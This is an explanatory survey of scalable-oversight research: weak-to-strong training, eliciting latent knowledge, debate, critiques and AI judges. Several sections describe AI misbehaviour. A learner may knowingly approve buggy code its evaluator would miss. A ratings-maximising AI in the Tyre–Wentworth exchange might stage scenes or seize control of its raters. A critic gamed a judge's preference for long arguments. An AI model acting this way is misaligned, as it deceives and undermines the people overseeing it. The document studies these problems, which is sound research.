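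Stopping early can help for a similar reason. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image-recognition network whose supervisor can use only easy clues. Suppose the supervisor recognises a dog by its face and has to guess when only the tail is visible. Many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels those correctly, so the learner can discover that tails also indicate dogs. It can then recognise dogs from their tails alone, which the supervisor cannot do.

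Oh and colleagues proved that, when data are plentiful, such a learner can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, training it until it matched every label removed the benefit. The result also requires enough pictures that contain both kinds of clue. If the supervisor is always wrong about the cases that involve tails, the learner has no correct labels for those cases to learn from.

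A learner can also filter out some of the noise caused by randomness in the supervisor's own training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes a Strong Model?* that a linear learner can do this while keeping the underlying patterns.

The GPT-4 experiments show signs of these effects. In reward modelling, the accuracy of a learner much larger than its supervisor often rose, then fell before the learner had seen all the labels once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked increased recovery by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language questions. Larger learners also copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller learners did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones when data are limited.

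### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

If a learner filters out some errors and keeps others, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. The letting agent described earlier has a squared error of 5, mostly from door colours. Suppose a second agent has a squared error of 3, all from misjudging the effect of age. A learner that sees only size and age will have an error of 1 if the first agent teaches it and 3 if the second does. A learner that also sees door colours will do better with the second agent.

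Li and Cai proved that choosing a supervisor generally requires knowing which errors the learner will inherit, even with complete information about the size of the supervisors' errors and how they overlap. Weighting supervisors by accuracy can give far too little weight to one whose errors are large but harmless. In a simulated set of supervisors, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the learner was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when they followed a pattern.

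There is some evidence of this in language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a learner that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by training on a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. They explain this by the two models having different knowledge, which combined is more than either has alone. The learner would gain less from a more accurate supervisor whose knowledge it already had.

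A developer might hope to find the best supervisor by collecting more examples and comparing the supervisors' answers. Li and Cai show that this can fail however many examples the developer collects. They construct two possible worlds in which each of two supervisors, A and B, gives exactly the same answers, but the truth is different:

| Labels the learner trains on | Learner's squared error in world 1 | Learner's squared error in world 2 |
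|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A's | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor B's | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| An equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The best mixture for that world | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The best mixture gives supervisor A five-eighths of the weight in world 1 and three-eighths in world 2. Without any correct answers, the two worlds look identical, so no method can determine which mixture to use. An equal mixture is the safest choice and has a loss of 0.25 in either world.

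*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method in which the learner adjusts during training how much weight it gives each of several supervisors. Li and Cai's example implies that such a method can't be right in every case unless it has information about the truth beyond the supervisors' answers.

### What a few trusted labels add

Trusted labels are answers from a source without systematic errors, such as experts who have time to check each case. Li and Cai found that a developer choosing between supervisors may need surprisingly few of them. In their two worlds, a single number is missing, which is how closely the truth follows the pattern on which the two possible learners disagree. With $m$ supervisors there are at most $m-1$ missing numbers, however many features the learner has. If the developer estimates them from $n$ trusted labels, the expected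 extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared value of a label. In the example, $v^2$ is 2.25 if the labels are exact. A hundred trusted labels would therefore reduce the expected cost of choosing the wrong mixture from 0.25 to at most 0.0225.

With enough trusted labels, the developer could train the learner on them directly and ignore the weak supervisors. The weak supervisors are most useful when trusted labels are scarce, the task is complicated, and some mixture of the supervisors' answers would teach the learner most of the task.

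A random sample of trusted labels can miss rare cases. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The labels might then show which supervisor is best for ordinary requests, but not how it handles dangerous ones.

These results apply to linear learners trained with squared error. They cover a large network if only its final linear layer is trained on the labels, but not the usual practice of training the whole network. They also don't cover the logistic penalty that developers use to train reward models on comparisons. All of Li and Cai's experiments used artificial data.

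Trusted labels have helped in practice, though by a different method. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether each of a weak model's answers was correct. The network reads the weak model's internal activity, which can contain signs of a mistake that the answer itself hides. The researchers trained it on questions with known answers, used it to pick the most reliable weak labels for other questions, and trained a larger model on those. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly in four of the tests:

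| Task and learner | Supervisor | Learner before training | Trained on unfiltered weak labels | Trained on filtered weak labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Maths competition, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

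On general knowledge, filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones for five of eight learners and better for one. In chess, filtered labels were better than correct ones for four of eight learners, but the larger OLMo2 models remained far behind. A chain in which each Qwen3 model taught the next larger one also worked well in chess, and the largest model solved 48.2% of the puzzles.

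The filtered labels beat correct ones in chess mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. It tended to choose easier puzzles, and about 95% of the weak model's moves on them matched the official solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the other 5% with official solutions, Qwen3-14B's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Some moves marked as mistakes in the dataset were stronger than the official ones.

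The general-knowledge results also show that the share of the gap recovered can overstate what a learner gained from weak labels. Before Qwen3-14B saw any of those labels, it was already far more accurate than its supervisor. By the formula that Burns and colleagues use, it had already recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the learner's accuracy before training, so their recovery figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

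Their filter needs questions with known answers in the same format as the new ones, and it became less reliable when they moved it from multiple-choice questions to chess. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to identify questions that the strong model can answer by itself. For these questions, they use the strong model's answers instead of the weak labels. This consistently improved on earlier methods in three benchmarks.

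### Do the results carry over to human raters?

A language model may copy people's mistakes more easily than those of a small model, because training on human writing gives it far more practice at predicting people. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic. In their tests with artificial supervisors, learners did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, although favouring the learner's own answers could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

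The kind of human error matters too. A reward model can average out many careless mistakes, but not raters' shared preference for answers that are long, confident or in agreement with them. A language model can easily represent these qualities, so the errors they cause are like the letting agent's mistake about old flats. A learner that can predict such errors will match the ratings better by reproducing them.

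Another difficulty is that Burns and colleagues mostly tested skills that people have already written about. The large models had probably been trained on similar questions with good answers, and the weak labels may only have prompted them to give that kind of answer. People may not have written good answers to the questions on which a future system surpasses them. The AlexNet test is some evidence against this worry, since the newer vision model had not been trained on any labelled images before it learned from AlexNet, yet it recovered 41.5% of the gap.

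With values, it is also harder to tell when the learner is right to disagree. A chess engine can show that a learner's move is better than its supervisor's. But if a learner trained to trust its own answers rejects a rater's judgement that a joke is cruel, it may be correcting a careless rating or overriding something the rater cares about. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, for the same reason that we can't separate a person's values from their mistakes by looking only at their behaviour. Trusted labels would help only if the people who supplied them had judged the joke more carefully than the rater did and by the same values.

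Burns and colleagues proposed checking their results by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also list noisy human labels as a subject for future work. A useful test would give raters tasks that are too hard for them but that experts can check afterwards, and compare the learner with both groups. It would also need to record which mistakes the raters shared, because a learner could beat the average rater by avoiding careless mistakes while keeping every bias the raters share.

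## Will the learner pursue what raters value or what they would approve?

A learner that knows more than its raters can give the answer it believes is correct, or it can work out which answer the raters would approve and give that one. As long as the raters are right, both methods produce the same answers, so we can't tell from the ratings which one the learner uses.

### The diamond and the camera

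Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and devices. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what a camera in the vault would show after each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. But some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to predict the video correctly, even though nobody watching the video could see it.

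Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what it knows about things its evaluators can't observe. The obvious method is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply the right answers in simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will stay truthful when the AI's plans become too complicated for them to follow.

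Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A "human simulator" instead works out what a person would conclude from the video. If the camera misses a theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

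The human simulator scores better than the translator if people label any training case wrongly, because it reproduces their mistake. Otherwise, the two reporters score the same. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor already has the information, but they want a method that works in the worst case. They also consider adding more cameras insufficient, because a more capable system might learn to fool those too.

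### Two impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI system learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. The paper uses the term "evaluation simulator" for a learner that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct. The evaluator can be a person, as in the vault example, or any other mechanism that marks answers.

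Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the learner considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. They proved that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable learner that observes enough to settle the question. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones. But developers can only reward answers that the evaluator thinks are true.

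The theorems concern robustly capable learners, which choose the policy that earns the most training reward under every change to their environment. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments, and earns reward when its answers match the real weather. If the system is robustly capable and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

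Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable learner is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the learner's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, suppose a code checker judges 1,000 programs, and 20 of them contain a subtle timing bug that the checker can recognise. The engineer judges the other 980 correctly. The table shows how many of the engineer's verdicts the checker can match:

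| What the engineer does with the 20 faulty programs | Matches if the checker is honest | Most matches it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Catches all 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses 8, with no visible pattern | 992 | 992 |
| Misses 8, which are the 8 longest | 992 | 1,000 |
| Misses 18, with no visible pattern | 982 | 998 |

In the second row, the checker can't tell which bugs the engineer will miss, so it still does best by being honest. In the third row, the engineer makes just as many mistakes, but the checker can predict them from the length of the program. In the last row, the checker does better by approving all 20 faulty programs, since the engineer will probably approve each one.

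In the proof, the learner is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so an optimal learner gives the verdict it expects. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that a robustly capable learner also has an accurate model of its environment, so when it expects the evaluator to be wrong, it believes the truth but gives a different answer. The proof establishes dishonesty only on questions where the evaluator makes a learnable mistake. On the other training questions, a learner that simulates the evaluator gives the same answers as an honest one.

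Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Let $D$ be the learner's answer, $Y$ the truth and $E$ the evaluator's verdict, and consider two goals:

$$U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=Y\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }D=E\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In training, $E$ always equals $Y$, so the same answers are best for both goals, and a learner that pursues $\tilde U$ gets a perfect score. When it later encounters code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, it approves the code. If the training method doesn't favor any one learner with a perfect score over another, it may produce this one.

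This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024), a fictional dialogue about AI risk, describes a simpler case. A system learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the system still went to the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to teach it the intended goal.

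The equivalent remedy for the code checker would be to train it on bugs that the engineer would miss. But someone would have to know about those bugs to reward the right answers, and that person would then be part of the evaluation. The checker could learn to predict this improved evaluation, and it would then still approve code with bugs that the evaluation misses.

### What the theorems assume

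Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either learner.

Real training methods may favour some solutions over others with the same score, because some are easier to find. The theorem doesn't establish the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. A method could reward behaviour alone and still reliably lead to the honest solution, if that solution were easier to learn.

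Both theorems also assume that the learner and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The theory doesn't cover a system with no category for "tree", and Friedl and colleagues point out that even defining an honest answer for such a system is hard. Differences in concepts would probably make the problem harder, but the theorems show that it exists even when the learner and the evaluator share the same concepts.

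Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the learner's answer affects nothing except its reward. A real verdict on code often has other effects, since people may run a program because the checker approved it. The theory also assumes that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world, so its mistakes come only from missing information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic.

### What behaviour can predict

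*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far observers can predict a system's actions in new situations by watching it closely in familiar ones. It starts with a favourable case, in which the observers know the system's goal and the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment.

Even then, its choices elsewhere can be uncertain. In their main example, a medical AI has learned how well two treatments work. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had. The table shows the share of patients each treatment helps, according to two models of the disease that both fit everything the AI has observed:

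| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under both models | 60% | 40% |
| New patients, under model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| New patients, under model 2 | 40% | 80% |

An AI that has learned model 1 will choose treatment A, and one that has learned model 2 will choose B. We can't tell from its earlier behaviour which model it has learned. The uncertainty comes from the other 60% of earlier patients, whom nobody has observed at the new blood pressure. The observations show only that A's advantage over B for the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

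Bellot and colleagues also found conditions under which observers can rule out some decisions. This is easier when the new circumstances were common in training, and observers can rule out more decisions if they have watched the system in several environments. But if they know that something has changed but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

The range widens when observers are uncertain about the AI's goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, and outcomes that are good by the official measure are also good by the AI's at least 90% of the time. By the AI's measure, A's advantage could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, it could be any possible value, from −100 to +100.

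The theorems about honesty assume that the learner's beliefs are accurate but its goal is uncertain, while in the medical example its goal is known and its beliefs are uncertain. Developers of a real system may be uncertain about both. A long record of correct verdicts on ordinary code is good evidence about more ordinary code, but weaker evidence about code that the engineer would misjudge.

### Ways to favour honesty

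A method could escape Theorem 5.2 by making training favour the honest learner over the simulator. One possibility is to penalise complexity. An evaluation simulator has to model the evaluator as well as the code, so a penalty on extra computation might favour the honest learner. But an honest learner has to translate its own concepts into human ones, which may be more complicated than predicting what people would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined a series of ways to favour honest reporters and concluded that none was sufficient in the worst case.

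Developers could also give feedback on what happens inside the model, since a simulator and an honest learner may behave identically while computing their answers differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest this approach as future work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some encouraging evidence, including experiments that found that models' internal activity contains information about whether statements are true. But finding this information does not show that a model's answers depend on it. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell what the model believes when they don't know the answer themselves.

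*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on evaluations of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Developers would then ask the model for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. For the code checker, the training data might include verdicts from a junior engineer, a senior engineer and a team given a week. The model could learn how verdicts change as the evaluation improves, and extend the pattern to an evaluator who misses nothing. But it could also take "ideal" to mean the team's standard, and every verdict in its training data would be consistent with that.

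### Does learning from feedback mean learning its errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A system that perfectly learned this explanation and maximised the ratings would favour situations in which people rate bad outcomes highly. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system would kill its raters.

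In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Eli Tyre questions this claim and John Wentworth, who wrote *The Pointers Problem*, defends it. Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be fatal, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong. Wentworth agrees that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but argues that human ratings are not. One of his everyday examples is that queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of a visitor's memory of it.

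Tyre suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy people might teach an AI a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth expects the AI to learn the concept but not to pursue it. When happiness and ratings differ in training, the AI is rewarded for the ratings, so training favours an AI that pursues ratings. Once in use, such an AI might stage scenes for a camera, fill a database with approvals, or lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

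Tyre objects that raters would surely punish an AI severely if it tried anything like this in a simulated test. Wentworth replies that an AI pursuing ratings would behave well in the simulation, because the real raters outside it would disapprove of bad behavior. If the AI could control the real raters, the same goal would lead it to do so. It would need to understand accurately how its training works, but it wouldn't need a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

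Tyre also points out that an AI might learn simple values, such as not hurting people, before it understands the rating process. Those values would have to generalise by the right amount. An AI that learned only not to stab people with pine-handled knives might still use a birch-handled one. One that generalised to "do whatever earns high ratings" would lose the protection the simple values offered. Wentworth expects highly capable systems to rely mainly on planning towards a goal, with fewer fixed habits than people have, but says this depends partly on how they become capable. Tyre is only tentatively persuaded.

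Their discussion anticipates both theorems. Wentworth says that fallible raters would push training towards an AI that pursues ratings, as in Theorem 5.1. If the raters knew everything, this pressure would disappear, but training would still not determine whether the AI wanted happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, as in Theorem 5.2.

A character in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* raises a different objection, which is that neural networks cope well with wrong labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when trained with twenty random labels for every correct one. If a picture of a 1 has 21 labels, the label "1" appears about three times and each other digit about twice, so the right answer is still the most common. The character therefore asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance.

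Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that this works only while the right label is the most common one. In experiments where one wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell to about 50%. The same threshold applies to the code checker. If the engineer is more likely to be wrong than right about a recognisable kind of program, honesty is no longer the checker's best policy for those programs. The digit experiments are therefore reassuring about occasional mistakes, but not about questions most raters get wrong.

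Even extreme optimisation of a flawed measure does not always end badly. A commenter on the dialogue describes a proof for measures that equal the true value plus an independent error. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, choosing outcomes with ever higher scores also leads to ever higher true value. Another commenter doubts that real errors are independent. Ratings can be high precisely because an outcome is bad in a hidden way, as with the tampered camera.

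### Why some learners still surpass their supervisors

Models trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than that model, which seems to conflict with the claim that optimal learners copy their evaluators' mistakes. One explanation is that some mistakes can't be predicted by a particular learner, and Theorem 5.1 does not apply to those. For example, the letting agent's prejudice about blue doors looks like random noise to a learner that sees only the size and age of each flat.

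Another explanation is that the learner is not optimal. In the code checker example, the engineer misses 18 of the 20 timing bugs. An honest checker already matches 98.2% of the engineer's verdicts, and learning to predict the misses would add only 1.6 percentage points. If training stops before the checker learns to predict them, it will be more accurate than the engineer. But it will earn less reward than it could have, so it is not robustly capable in the theorem's sense.

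Either protection could weaken as learners observe more and train longer. But in experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger learners copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, so greater capability does not always bring a learner closer to the theorem's ideal.

People on both sides of the dispute over Yudkowsky's claim cite those experiments. In one rough reading of the results for language questions, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the learner agrees with about 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of all questions, then, the learner alone is wrong on about 6%, and both are wrong on about 28%. Defenders of the claim treat the 28% as evidence that copied errors are already the main limit on accuracy. Critics reply that some questions are hard for both models, so the learner would have got many of them wrong even with correct labels.

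A system trained on human ratings may learn the task before it learns the raters' mistakes. If so, developers could stop training in between, but Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to find the best moment to stop. Developers will not have such labels for mistakes that neither they nor their raters can recognise.

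## How far can help for the raters close the gap?

Developers may get some of those missing labels by helping raters recognise more mistakes. They can tell raters what the learner can do, or allow for raters' false beliefs, but neither step helps a rater who cannot follow the work. To help those raters, researchers have mostly turned to AI systems that help people judge other AI systems.

### Critiques

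One model writes an answer, a second writes a critique listing the answer's problems, and the rater reads both before giving a rating. This method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. For example, an engineer who has missed a timing bug in a long program may see it within a minute after reading in a critique which two lines conflict.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to criticise code. For code with mistakes that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". They also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone,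 but reported fewer invented ones.

To do that, the raters had to tell a real bug from an invented one. When they can't, a second critic could criticise the first, which is roughly how debate works.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A person who could not have answered the question alone picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Debate relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

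*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong answer. Both could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

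Later experiments made the same comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on technologies that few of them would know much about. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the AI's help:

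| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, unseen stories | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technologies | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Judges who had no help scored the 60% in the first row. Debate brought people close to the 89% scored on similar questions by readers who had the full text. But these judges lacked only information, and genuine quotations could supply it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

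In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time after a single adviser wrongly argued against it. Debate's advantage over a single adviser came mostly from judges with mainstream views. Sceptics ended up 4.7 percentage points more accurate with debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their judges, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. This is closer to the problem of supervising a more capable system, and the final accuracy was much lower. The debate group also started below 50%, so about half of its gain only brought it to chance. People who read a debate and then answered a related question were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the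 judges discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a large fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, compared nine kinds of AI help with no help for raters checking sentences from Gemini's answers. On the 280 sentences that the AI checker was least sure about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. A one-round debate did not improve on this, but showing raters just the checker's search results and selected quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%.

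Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict cancelled the benefit of the evidence. Raters relied on the verdict too much, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate.

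Debate also has a theoretical problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rules that provably deal with such obfuscated arguments, but only for problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that tiny errors in the judgements behind an answer don't change the answer.

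### Splitting a task into parts

A person can judge an argument in parts rather than as a whole. A model divides the task into smaller questions, the person answers or checks each one, and the model combines the results. For this to work, people must be able to judge each part, and the right answers to the parts must together give the right answer to the whole. The second condition can fail. For example, a tenant might check a lease clause by clause and find nothing wrong, although two of the clauses together create a penalty.

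Small errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts, and a person judges each correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, if the errors are independent.

Repeated checks of the same claim have the opposite effect. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 20%, a false claim would pass three independent checks less than 1% of the time. Checks that tend to miss the same errors give much less protection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify, on the grounds that weak judges handle these better than competing speeches.

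The largest recent test with people had discouraging results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. In one version, Gemini split each question into parts and answered each part several times. If its answers to a part mostly agreed, it filled in that part as a suggestion the rater could change. It left the other parts for the rater to answer.

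Groups of three raters, deciding by majority or most common vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions without help and 64.5% with this help. But on questions that Gemini got wrong alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall gain came from questions that Gemini already got right, where it didn't need the raters' help. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

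One reason may be that the raters had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Help from Claude Sonnet, which suggested up to three answers in random order, had a similar effect. Accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

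These figures matter for training because raters' feedback is most useful where the learner is wrong. Help that makes raters more accurate on average can still make their feedback worse if it leads them to repeat the learner's mistakes.

### AI raters and shared mistakes

Developers can also replace the raters with AI systems, which resemble the learner more than people do. An AI rater can read a thousand pages of code without getting tired, and it may have learned the tax rule that the client has never heard of. AI raters have their own weaknesses, including verdicts that change under pressure, but they help when work is too difficult for people to follow.

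The resemblance becomes a problem when the judge and the learner make the same mistakes. One way to measure this is error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose a learner and a judge each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 68%, and the judge approves 20% of the learner's wrong answers. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is instead 84%, then $k$ is 0.5 and the judge approves 60% of those wrong answers, so it catches half as many of the learner's mistakes even though its accuracy is unchanged.

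Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable, so using a judge from another company may not be enough.

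More recent evidence fits this concern. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while the errors of people and either model had a correlation of about 0.41. If someone could pick the right answer whenever either source had it, pairing people with one of these models would be 78% to 79% accurate, compared with 75% for pairing the two models. This comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't measure the trend.

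An AI judge can also make mistakes that the learner does not share, and the learner can be trained to exploit them, just as it can with people's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a smaller model as its judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the correct answers.

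The stability is more useful than the two extra points, since developers without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. But the critic had to stay within 150 words. In early trials without this limit, it learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments by writing at great length, and it won almost every time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critics improved an AI judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as evidence in themselves and check less for itself. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds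 of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that developers could test a critic and judge before relying on them.

If people and AI make different mistakes, another option is to use both. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of human raters. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and the combination 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. This worked because the checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 arrangements for choosing between human and AI answers. Even with the best rule picked for each after the fact, the results averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources alone. Choosing by confidence also means that nobody reviews a mistake the AI is sure about.

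### A learner that asks

The learner's side offers a different remedy. Instead of settling on one guess about what a person wants, the learner can stay uncertain and ask when the evidence is ambiguous. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

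$$R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it as the person acts. It gains from learning more about $\theta$ because its own reward depends on it, and the person gains from teaching it.

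Suppose an assistant has to book a flight. It assigns a 60% probability to the user preferring the direct flight and 40% to the cheapest. Booking the right flight scores 10 points, booking the wrong one scores 0, and asking first subtracts 1 point for the user's time. Booking the direct flight without asking scores 6 points on average. If users' answers reveal the right choice 95% of the time, asking first scores $9.5-1=8.5$ on average.

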